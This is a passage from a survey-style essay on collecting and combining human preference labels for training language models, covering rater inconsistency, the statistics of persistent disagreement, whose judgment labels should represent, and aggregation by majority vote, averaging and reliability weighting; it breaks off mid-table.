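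Raters below the median on this measure were also stricter, giving harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it. Keeping only this "consistent" half therefore produces a stricter panel, and some verdicts flip for that reason alone. In the paper's simulations with panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when panels were drawn only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters and counting the flips would be a useful comparison.

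Individual raters can also be inconsistent. A few of the 44 cases are hard to explain except by inattention. For example, when a model merely repeated the user's words, the same rater scored this 91 once and 50 another time. Studies that deliberately ask raters to judge the same answers again provide better evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when testing models. Some of the 32% that changed will have moved to or from "about the same", which is a milder change than switching sides, but many of these choices would still have been different on another day.

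How often raters contradict themselves depends on the task, so no single rate of inconsistency applies to every dataset. Raters for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two answers were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Each rater's judgments were highly stable, but raters still disagreed with each other. Their scores correlated at only 0.467 for overall similarity and at 0.688 for form.

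Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers should check that raters have stable preferences before modeling them, even if their figures for how often raters lack them are too high. They also point out that such checks can't detect when raters interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass any consistency test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though vague instructions caused it.

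### Three pools behind one 60/40 split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of ordinary preference labels can separate stable disagreement from noise without new questions.

They assume that each rater has a stable type, which may include values, taste and how the rater reads the task. Code a preference for A over B as +1, a preference for B as −1, and no clear preference as 0. The zero covers ties, refusals to choose and answers that the rater can't compare. If it were possible to ask a rater of type $z$ about the pair again and again, the average response would be some number $m(z)$ between −1 and +1. Someone who always prefers A has $m = 1$, and someone who picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has $m = 0.2$. Three quantities then describe the whole pool:

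$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = P(\text{response} = 0)$$

Here $\mu$ is the pool's overall lean towards A. The persistent disagreement, $\tau$, measures how far apart raters' individual averages are, so it excludes inconsistency in a single rater's answers. $\alpha$ is how often raters have no clear preference.

Now force everyone to choose, and suppose that raters without a preference in effect toss a fair coin. The share of votes for A is

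$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. Labels from different anonymous raters are independent draws with this probability, so collecting more of them improves the estimate of $\mu$ but gives no information about $\tau$ or $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues also derive the exact ranges that remain possible, which are any $\alpha$ up to $1-|\mu|$ and any $\tau$ up to $1-\alpha-\mu^2$.

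For the A–B pair in the 60/40 pool, $\mu = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $0.96 - \alpha$. Three different pools fit the same votes. In the firm split, which is the 60/40 pool itself, 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the wavering pool, every rater picks A with probability 0.6 each time. In the pool with hidden ties, 20% always prefer A, while the other 80% find the answers equally good and choose at random.

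| Pool | Votes for A | Two raters differ | One rater differs on a repeat | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm split | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Wavering | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden ties | 60% | 48% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A developer who has only the votes can't tell the three cases apart, even though it would make sense to handle them differently, by averaging out the wavering, treating the hidden ties as ties, and thinking hard about the firm split.

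Repeat questions reveal $\tau$. Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be two forced choices, coded +1 and −1. Their product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so they differ with probability $(1 - \mathbb{E}[YY'])/2$. If the choices come from two random raters, they are independent and the average product is $\mu^2$. If they come from the same rater, the average product for that rater is $m(z)^2$, and over the whole pool it is $\mathbb{E}[m(Z)^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$. The two rates of disagreement are therefore

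$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the 60/40 pool, two raters disagree about A and B 48% of the time and no rater disagrees with themselves, so the difference between the two rates is 0.48 − 0 = 0.96/2. The difference is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 in the wavering pool and 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.16/2 with the hidden ties. In the pool of careless raters who all share one ranking, both rates are 0.32 on every pair, so the difference is again zero.

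The identity also limits how much persistent disagreement a dataset can contain, because two random raters from the same pool differ on a forced choice at most half the time on average. If the 32% self-contradiction rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had come from forced choices, average $\tau$ could be at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36.

Repeats alone can't measure $\alpha$. A pool in which every rater is undecided 80% of the time and picks A the other 20% of the time produces the same repeat data as the wavering pool. If raters can abstain, the developer can measure $\alpha$ directly by counting how often they do, but can't tell whether those who do choose would choose the same way again. The developer needs both repeats and an option to abstain to identify all three quantities. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes a related distinction, for ratings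 in general, between raters' mistakes and the effect of making them pick one option when several seem right.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data built to match their assumptions, and real raters will break some of these. Raters must judge a repeated comparison afresh. If they remember what they clicked and want to look consistent, $D_{\text{within}}$ comes out too low and $\tau$ too high. If their preferences change between sessions, $D_{\text{within}}$ comes out too high and $\tau$ too low. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left will seem to have firm preferences if the repeat keeps the same layout, and will contradict themselves every time if the layout is reversed. Undecided raters may also lean towards the longer answer instead of choosing at random, which mixes their indecision into $\mu$.

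Two raters who read the instructions differently also have stable types, so a large $\tau$ does not prove that people hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues say explicitly that their method identifies persistent variation but cannot be used to judge whether that variation deserves respect, which is a question about whose judgment the labels should represent.

### Splitting the variation in scores

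For scores and other labels, the same idea leads to a variance decomposition. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

In this model, $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, and the other three terms are kinds of error. Item difficulty, $\beta_j$, affects every rater, as when a sentence about "a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it unclear what can talk. The rater's tendency, $\rho_i$, is stable across occasions. For example, a rater with medical knowledge might correctly mark a claim about vitamin D as true both times, while another marks it as false both times. Momentary noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$, is the remaining error, as when a distracted rater clicks "false" despite knowing that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

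The formula assumes one true label per item. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which each rater has their own true label, for tasks such as judging hate speech. In that version, a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority may be correctly reporting their own true label. The researchers propose a test of which version fits a dataset better, and tried it on labels for whether one sentence follows from another. For preference data, the choice of version determines whether a rater's consistent preference for short answers counts as bias or as what the developer set out to measure.

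*Two Emojis of Difference* gives an example of such a decomposition. Three raters scored the emojis that each system chose for a set of sentences. Differences in how generous the raters were overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance. Another 22.9% came from raters reacting differently to particular sentences, and 7.3% came from sentences that everyone scored higher or lower. The residual was 32.6%.

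The 29.1% is an offset between raters, which cancels out in comparisons. The 22.9% looks more like real differences of taste, though a single round of scoring can't show whether they would last. The 32.6% residual has no clear meaning, because the analysis has no separate term for how one rater reacts to one system's emojis for one sentence. It therefore mixes strong, lasting dislikes of particular outputs with misclicks. With only three raters, the shares describe these three people more than raters in general, and leaving one out could change which system came first.

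### Collecting labels that separate the causes

A developer who is about to collect preference labels can avoid much of this uncertainty at modest cost by repeating the question for some pairs, letting raters say that neither answer is better, recording an ID for each rater, and asking for written reasons.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% adds 500 labels and $250 to a budget of $5,000. However, if those 10,000 items are all different, each has only one rater, so the repeats show how often raters contradict themselves but not how often they contradict each other. The identity requires both rates. Having a second rater label the same 500 items costs another $250, which brings the added cost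 to $500, or 10% of the original budget.

This is enough to estimate average persistent disagreement, because the identity also holds for averages over many pairs. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the estimate of average $\tau$ has a margin of about 0.12. The same $500 would be better spent on labels from fifty people than from five, because five people represent a population poorly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge an individual's reliability.

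Deciding whether one particular pair shows persistent disagreement takes far more labels. Saravanan and colleagues derive a number of repeats that guarantees the right decision at 95% confidence, which is about 9,000 for a single pair under their simulation settings. This bound is very cautious. Their simulations used at most 64 repeats per pair, but also 512 ordinary labels per pair, and few developers could afford even that many for more than a handful of pairs. Estimating $\mu$ from a few labels and squaring the estimate also underestimates $\tau$, by 0.24 on average for a 60/40 pair with four labels. Directly counting disagreements between different raters avoids this problem.

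The details of the repeat matter as much as the number. The developer should

- draw the repeated pairs at random, since pairs chosen because raters had disagreed would exaggerate $D_{\text{between}}$;
- hide the earlier choice and reverse the order of the answers;
- keep the prompt, both answers and any earlier conversation the same;
- include a few pairs with identical answers, to catch people who aren't reading.

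*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used such catch items. Raters gave the top similarity score in all 16 checks in one round and 15 of 16 in the next, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreements on the other pairs.

A tie option is easy to add, but "about the same" and "I can't judge this" should be separate buttons. Calling two poems equally good is a useful judgment, but if a rater can't follow either of two answers about quantum mechanics, the developer needs someone else to judge that pair. Ghafouri and colleagues advise tracking how often people use an "unsure" option and not penalizing them for it. Some raters will use it to save effort, and the repeated pairs help here too, because they show whether the same person calls the same pair a tie again. Since a tie option changes the task, the developer should offer it on the repeated pairs as well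 as the originals. The formula for $\tau$ assumes forced choices, so a developer who wants to use it can ask raters who call a tie which answer they would pick if they had to.

Rater IDs are needed to match a rater's repeat judgment to the original one and to estimate any rater's stable tendencies. The IDs can be random numbers, as in PRISM. They also allow a rough check for stable preferences when no pairs are repeated. If someone picks the shorter response in nearly all of 200 different pairs, a preference for brevity explains this better than chance does.

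Written reasons can help explain disagreement that persists, but people's explanations of their own choices are unreliable. In an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 crowdworkers compared pairs of AI answers. The researchers secretly swapped some of their choices, so that people saw the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Each person went through four swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all of them. Some justified the swapped answer with reasons that fitted it. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, without noticing or mentioning that anything was wrong.

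Raters' reasons are most useful when the developer can check them against something else. If raters split over who is president of South Africa and one of them writes that Ramaphosa holds the office, the developer can look it up and correct the others. If a rater writes that a long answer about a necklace was tiresome, there is no fact to look up, but the developer can use the rater's ID to see whether that person usually prefers short answers. The developer can keep costs down by asking for reasons only on the repeated pairs.

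## Deciding whose judgment the labels stand for

Suppose a developer has repeated the questions, checked that the raters have real preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues advise, and found that 60% really do prefer the long answer A and 40% the short answer B. The developer now knows why the labels are split but not what to do about it. If the company has a style guide that calls for brief answers, the raters who chose A are wrong. If the company wants to know what its users like, no rater is wrong, and the split is part of what it wanted to learn. A label is noisy only if it differs from what it should have matched, so the developer has to decide what the labels should match before calling any of them noise. The decision also affects the model. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), when raters hold several valid interpretations, the way a developer combines their labels determines which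 interpretations the model can still learn from.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne describes three roles for raters, each with a different reason for a developer to act on their judgments. If raters extend the designers' judgment, their labels save the designers time but give them no reason to change their minds. If raters supply evidence, it is irrational for designers to ignore it, even when they disagree with it. If raters have authority, their votes count because of who cast them, as jurors' votes do, whether or not they are correct. Coyne doubts that a lone contractor could have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

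The table applies this scheme to a stable 60/40 split. The advice on recruiting, wording, checks and targets comes from Coyne, and the interpretations of the split follow from that advice.

| Role of the raters | What a stable 60/40 split means | Whom to recruit | Example wording | Is agreement a fair quality check? | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Some raters have not learned the standard, or the standard has a gap | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, especially agreement with the designers' own labels | One label |
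| Evidence about a fact | One side is wrong, or the two sides read the question differently | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Yes, but raters can share an error | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided roughly 60/40 | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | No | The proportion |
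| Authority | The panel is divided and needs a fair way to settle the matter | A random, representative panel | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | No | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual default |

The third row needs care because asking raters what most people prefer doesn't measure how divided the public is. If 60% of the public prefers A and everybody knows this, every rater will answer A, and the split will be 100 to 0. A 60/40 split would mean that raters are unsure where the majority lies. Coyne's example wording therefore suits raters who are good at judging their community, and for them agreement is a reasonable check. A developer who wants to measure the division should ask a representative sample what each person prefers.

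Majority rule also has a weakness in the fourth row. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they have other chances to be in the majority. But if the same 40% want brevity on every prompt, they lose every time.

### Which roles existing pipelines give their raters

Coyne sorts several well-known projects by role, mostly according to how their researchers explain their choices. InstructGPT is his main example of extension, partly because OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff in hiring. He puts *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, in the same group because its researchers explained the task to contractors partly through about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

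In Anthropic's early paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light checking. They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement with anyone.

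Coyne also puts DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow in the evidence category. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters tried to make the agent break one specific rule, such as a ban on financial advice, and then marked whether it had. Coyne's classification is debatable. Whether the agent broke a rule may be a factual question, but the raters were extending a standard already set by DeepMind's researchers, who wrote the rules with help from an in-house lawyer on legal, financial and medical advice.

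Coyne gives two examples of authority. In jury learning, a designer chooses whose predicted judgments decide the outcome. A 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues gives priority to the groups for which a model performs worst.

Some combinations of roles are coherent. A jury's verdict can bind people both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members come from the public at random. Designers can also adopt the community's view as their own standard, and then raters who report that view are extending the designers' judgment too. But a panel can't have independent authority if the designers remove members who disagree with them. Coyne describes three ways in which pipelines go wrong by mixing roles:

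- *Self-defeat*: one part of the pipeline works against another, as when a developer wants to learn community standards but drops raters who disagree with its staff.
- *Fragmentation*: the instructions don't tell raters whose standard to use, so some follow company policy, others guess at public opinion, and others give their own view.
- *Misattribution*: the developer credits experts or the public with decisions that it largely made itself, and so appears to share responsibility that it still has.

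Anthropic's paper weakens one of his examples of self-defeat. He writes that Anthropic diluted its raters' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but the paper describes the channel as a way to make sure that workers were paid fairly and could report problems.

Coyne's example of fragmentation is more convincing. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining by whose standard. He suggests that instructions like these may partly explain why raters so often disagree. An experiment on hate speech gives this some support.

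### The case for a written standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labeling, in which raters express their own beliefs, from prescriptive labeling, in which raters apply a belief the designers have written down. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They reported agreement as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

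| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed no more than the first, and the posts that divided raters didn't differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question asks them to apply a standard. A developer who tells raters only to "choose the more helpful answer" has probably collected personal opinions, even if that wasn't the intent.

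The second group's result is the best argument for treating disagreement as a training problem. A company is responsible for what its model writes, so it has good reason to decide what the model should write and to teach raters to recognize it. When raters then disagree, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and both problems can be fixed. Outsiders can also read a written standard and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of 40 contractors.

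Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed this approach thoroughly in *BeaverTails*, a safety dataset from Peking University. They hired about 70 raters from a pool of roughly 200, requiring each to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers inspected at least 10% of the data and accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% of it. For the first two weeks they rejected every batch. Raters and researchers disagreed about how a model should handle topics such as gun control, and about whether a false answer counts as harmful. The researchers then had raters check each exchange against 14 categories of harm before ranking any answers. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

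Two raters who each match a yes-or-no standard 90% of the time, and who err independently, should agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an exchange was safe, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. The guidelines seem to have given them a shared standard for the yes-or-no question and much less of one for comparisons. The inspectors may also have approved any ranking that looked reasonable, which is an easier test than matching a second label made independently.

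High agreement also doesn't show that the standard is good. The *BeaverTails* guidelines put encouraging users to take part in demonstrations in the same category, violence and incitement, as arson and street shootings. A rater who sees no harm in encouraging someone to attend a peaceful march would count as inaccurate and would probably stop objecting after enough feedback. The disagreement would then disappear from the data, but only because the researchers had settled it when they wrote the guidelines.

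The designers may not share a single judgment for the labels to stand for. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers picked the same best answer out of four only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other, where guessing would give 25% (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). If two researchers differ on four items in ten, a rater's score against the gold labels depends a good deal on which researcher wrote them. The researchers could discuss the items until they agreed, but they would have to do that before testing raters.

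### Questions with an answer that a majority can miss

A majority vote is a poor way to determine who is president of South Africa. If 60% of raters choose the answer that names Jacob Zuma because they remember him in office, the developer should correct them, however stable their belief is. The other 40% are right, so the developer should not treat their choice as a minority preference to be given some weight. A target of 0.6 for the Zuma answer would make no sense as a statement about who is president.

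Voting can still help where no one can look up the answer. The classic argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently. If 60% of a large pool of raters is right about a question, the majority in a random panel of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority in a panel of 25 is right 85% of the time. If 60% of the pool shares a misconception, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. Adding raters therefore helps only if raters are more often right than wrong about that kind of question, and you can't tell whether they are from how much they agree.

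Ordinary raters often seem poorly equipped to judge facts. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. DeepMind made the job easier by showing Sparrow's raters the web passage behind an answer and asking separately whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. Even so, its researchers report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to make these judgments.

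People can have relevant expertise without a degree. If the question is whether a remark would hurt the people it is about, those people may notice harms that others miss, and a 40% minority of raters may include nearly everyone who knows what the remark means. Coyne concludes that for questions like this the rater pool should be diverse, and that matching each group's share of the population matters less.

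### Splits with no fact behind them

Two raters can agree on all the facts about the two necklace answers, including their length and content, and still choose differently. A majority label would then imply a consensus that doesn't exist. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes this view of preference data in general, arguing that raters who weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone differently have made no error, and that their differences reflect the plurality of human values.

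This is right about how raters weigh these qualities, but the labels also reflect raters' factual mistakes. A rater with unusual priorities may know that the Zuma answer is out of date and still prefer it for its friendly tone. Another rater may give it the same label because they mistakenly think Zuma is president.

Even when a question has no factual answer, raters should not necessarily decide it. Coyne thinks either the designers' judgment or a panel's authority may be appropriate, depending on what is at stake. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, so it may choose a cheerful or formal tone without consulting anyone. On politically contested questions, where the model may affect many people who have no say in the company, he favors binding input from the public. Such input makes responsibility harder to assign, since a developer who defers to a panel can blame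 the panel for the result.

Hardly any rater pool could serve as such a panel. About 20 crowdworkers produced around 80% of Anthropic's data at the stage when the researchers chose whom to keep, and the researchers recruited on that platform only in the United States. Even with a true random sample of 20 people, a 60% result would have a margin of error of about 21 points, too wide to show which side had the majority. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item. They cite a study with 641 raters, which brings the margin down to about four points, but it covered only 15 texts. A margin of error also accounts only for chance, so if contractors like long answers more than users do, recruiting a thousand more contractors would only make the estimate of contractors' preferences more precise.

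The developer also has to name the population the labels represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose preferences define success. To show why, they describe a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. The first group chooses option A 80% of the time and the second 20%, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The model's overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A rater pool can likewise match the public's overall split while misrepresenting the groups within it.

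Raters in a balanced pool may still not give their own opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and found that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants, because they could lose pay if they don't. The review is a thematic reading of the literature, so it doesn't measure how common this is, but a 90% match requirement like the one in *BeaverTails* gives raters an obvious reason to do it. That is fine if the raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but a developer that later presents their labels as public opinion is partly reporting its own.

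Designers also choose the question and the rule for combining the answers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same raters could reasonably have reversed some of their choices between the two. Coyne replies that an institution can create a body and then be bound by it, as governments do with independent agencies. This is a fair answer in principle, but it holds for a particular developer only if a panel's decision would stand even if the developer disliked it. A developer who wants to claim a panel's authority should commit to accepting its decision before seeing the votes.

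### One prompt, three questions

Because different roles suit different questions, Coyne recommends that developers split the judgment into separate dimensions instead of asking for one overall preference. They would then choose the raters, wording, checks and combining rule for each dimension.

Suppose a user asks, "Who won the 2020 US election? My uncle and I have a bet on it." One answer names Joe Biden, a second names Biden and adds a joke about the uncle, and a third politely declines to discuss elections. If 60% of raters prefer the third answer to the second, the developer can't tell whether those raters dislike the joke or think a chatbot should stay out of politics.

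Under Coyne's scheme, accuracy depends on evidence, and the developer can check answers against the certified result. The first two answers pass, and the third makes no claim to check. Tone is the company's decision, so trained raters apply its style guide to the joke. Refusal goes to a representative panel, because Coyne thinks that staying silent on a political controversy raises a question of democratic legitimacy even when the underlying fact is clear. If the panel votes 60 to 40 for declining, the model withholds a true answer. A panel could have the standing to set that policy, though it may be a bad one, but no vote could justify an answer that names Donald Trump as the winner.

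The split makes the disagreement much easier to interpret, but it also moves some important decisions outside the panel. Somebody has to decide whether this is a political controversy or simply a factual question, and if the developer calls it factual, the panel never sees it. The dimensions can also conflict. An answer that presents "both sides" of who won might satisfy a neutrality rule and still mislead the user.

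A dimension of quality can also go unrated. Under the *BeaverTails* guidelines, raters ignore correctness when they rank helpfulness, and consider it under safety only where it bears on personal safety, law or morality. The guidelines give an example of a safe response in which a model answers a question about what happened on January 6th with a false story about an election in Ukraine, an error that neither ranking would penalize.

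Some evidence suggests that separate questions are easier to answer. *Safe RLHF* reports that when a single overall preference replaced separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, agreement between crowdworkers dropped and the approval rate in quality inspections fell from at least 90% to below 80%. But raters applied the researchers' standards on both dimensions, so the result doesn't test Coyne's further proposal to give some of the questions to different people with different standing.

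The developer still has to combine the dimensions. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking the same thing again about the weights, that is, whether designers, evidence or a panel should set them. In practice designers have set them, and the details matter. *Safe RLHF* trains for helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Sparrow, when it chooses among candidate answers, multiplies two numbers:

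$$\text{score} = \sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$. Suppose all 23 of Sparrow's rules enter the formula. An answer of average appeal that certainly follows every rule scores 0.50. A second answer has a 99% chance of breaking one rule and certainly follows the rest, but raters would prefer it to an average answer 73% of the time. It scores 0.73 × 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.60, so it ranks higher. With the same labels, the second answer would have scored 0.007 if the designers had counted only the rule most likely to be broken.

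## Combining labels by majority vote, averaging and reliability weighting

Even when a developer has chosen the questions and raters well, raters will often give the same pair conflicting labels, which the developer then needs to combine into one. The simplest methods use only the labels, before any reward model is involved. The developer can take a majority vote, average the scores, or give more weight to raters who seem more accurate.

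### Majority vote

For a majority vote, the developer asks an odd number of raters to compare two answers and records the answer with more votes as better. By Condorcet's argument, if three raters err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 for exactly two).

When three raters from the 60/40 pool compare A with B, the majority prefers A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The other 35.2% of panels produce the label B, even though no rater has made a mistake. The label therefore depends partly on who is on the panel, and a second panel of three would contradict the first 46% of the time.

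Larger panels give steadier labels, but if the developer keeps only the winner of each vote, they also make the dataset less representative of the rater pool. For example, the pool might split 60/40 between a long answer and a short one on each of 1,000 pairs. With one rater per pair, about 600 labels favor the long answer, which matches opinion in the pool. With three raters per pair, about 650 do, with 25 about 850, and with a very large panel all 1,000. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) makes a similar point about ratings, arguing that a vote always discards the ratings of people with less popular opinions, which moves the estimate away from the population's average.

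Majority voting also magnifies small biases that raters share. If two answers are equally good but each rater picks the longer one 55% of the time, a single label favors length 55% of the time, a majority of five 59%, and a majority of 25 69%. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect on the gap between labels for two groups, such as texts by men and texts by women, and describes majority voting in small crowds as a "bias accumulator". When raters lean the same way, the paper's upper bound on this gap in the majority label grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

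They also calculate the share of competent raters a vote needs. If competent raters are right with probability ½ + ε and everyone else may be wrong every time, that share must exceed 1/(1 + 2ε). For example, if competent raters are right 80% of the time, they must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd.

With three or more answers, separate majority votes on each pair can produce a cycle that no rater holds. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The 60/40 pool avoids the problem because one camp has a majority, but the combined ranking is then that camp's ranking, A, B, C. It preserves only the other camp's preference for B over C, which both camps share.

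### Averaging scores

In averaging, each rater gives each answer a numerical score, and the developer takes the mean for each answer. The reward model can learn to predict that mean, or the developer can label the answer with the higher mean as the better one. Averaging works best when raters are trying to measure the same thing on the same scale and err in both directions, because their errors then partly cancel. If their errors are also independent, averaging four raters' scores halves the typical error of a single score.

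Unlike a majority vote, an average takes account of how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, giving it 70 out of 100 and B 60, while the other 40% give A 10 and B 90. The mean is 46 for A and 72 for B, so B wins even though most raters prefer A. With a 60/40 split, the minority's choice wins if the gap between their two scores is more than one and a half times the majority's gap. Many people would find this result fairer than the vote's. But a model that learns to predict 46 for A is predicting a score far from the 70 or 10 that each rater gave.

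The size of a gap also depends on how people use the scale. Suppose the 60% are cautious scorers who stay between 35 and 65, and they give A 60 and B 45. The 40% use the whole range from 0 to 100 and give A 40 and B 70. B again has the higher average, 55 to 52. But the majority's 15-point gap is half the range they use, while the minority's 30-point gap is only 30% of theirs. We can't tell from the scores for this one pair whether the minority feels more strongly or just uses a wider range of scores.

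With more ratings from each person, the developer can try to correct for this. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction with four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's score into that rater's score. Its slope says how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, and its offset says how generous the rater is to begin with.
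3. Estimate how much raters really differ. To do this, take the variance of the fitted slopes and subtract the part that comes from having only a few ratings per person. Repeat this for the offsets.
4. Pull each rater's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly for people with few ratings.

The last step, called shrinkage, uses the formula

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,\theta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-w_j)\,\theta^{\text{average}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{D}{D+V_j}$$

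where $\theta_j$ is rater $j$'s slope or offset, $D$ is the variance between raters from step 3, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in that rater's own fit. For example, take an average offset of 60 and a strict rater whose own ratings suggest 40. If the rater has given five scores and $V_j$ is three times $D$, then $w_j$ is 0.25 and the estimate is 55. After fifty scores $V_j$ is a tenth as large, and the estimate moves to about 45.

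Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants. Using a single line for everyone predicted people's scores with a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Using a separate line for each person without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line. On PluriHarms the reduction was 9.66%. Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%.

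PEBS improves the scores only modestly. The typical error is still large, at 23 points on a 100-point scale. PEBS also can't improve predictions of which answer someone prefers, because it adjusts scores along a rising straight line, which never changes the order of two scores. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. An offset matters most when different people score different answers, because one answer may happen to get the strict raters.

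To use the correction for pooling, a developer could subtract each rater's offset from their scores and divide by their slope before averaging. Raj tested predictions of individual scores, not labels pooled this way. Dividing by the slope would also remove real differences in how strongly people feel in general, because someone who cares a great deal about every answer looks just like someone who uses the whole scale. The corrected scores would still show how strongly a rater feels about one pair compared with other pairs.

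The correction needs at least five ratings per person and does harm with only about three. Even with enough data, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that this could hurt underrepresented groups if their members tend to give fewer ratings. Demographic traits can't replace a person's own ratings. Of the six traits Raj checked, only gender had a detectable link with how raters used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

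Even uncorrected averages may make better training data than votes. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement by how much the trained model's toxicity fell:

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
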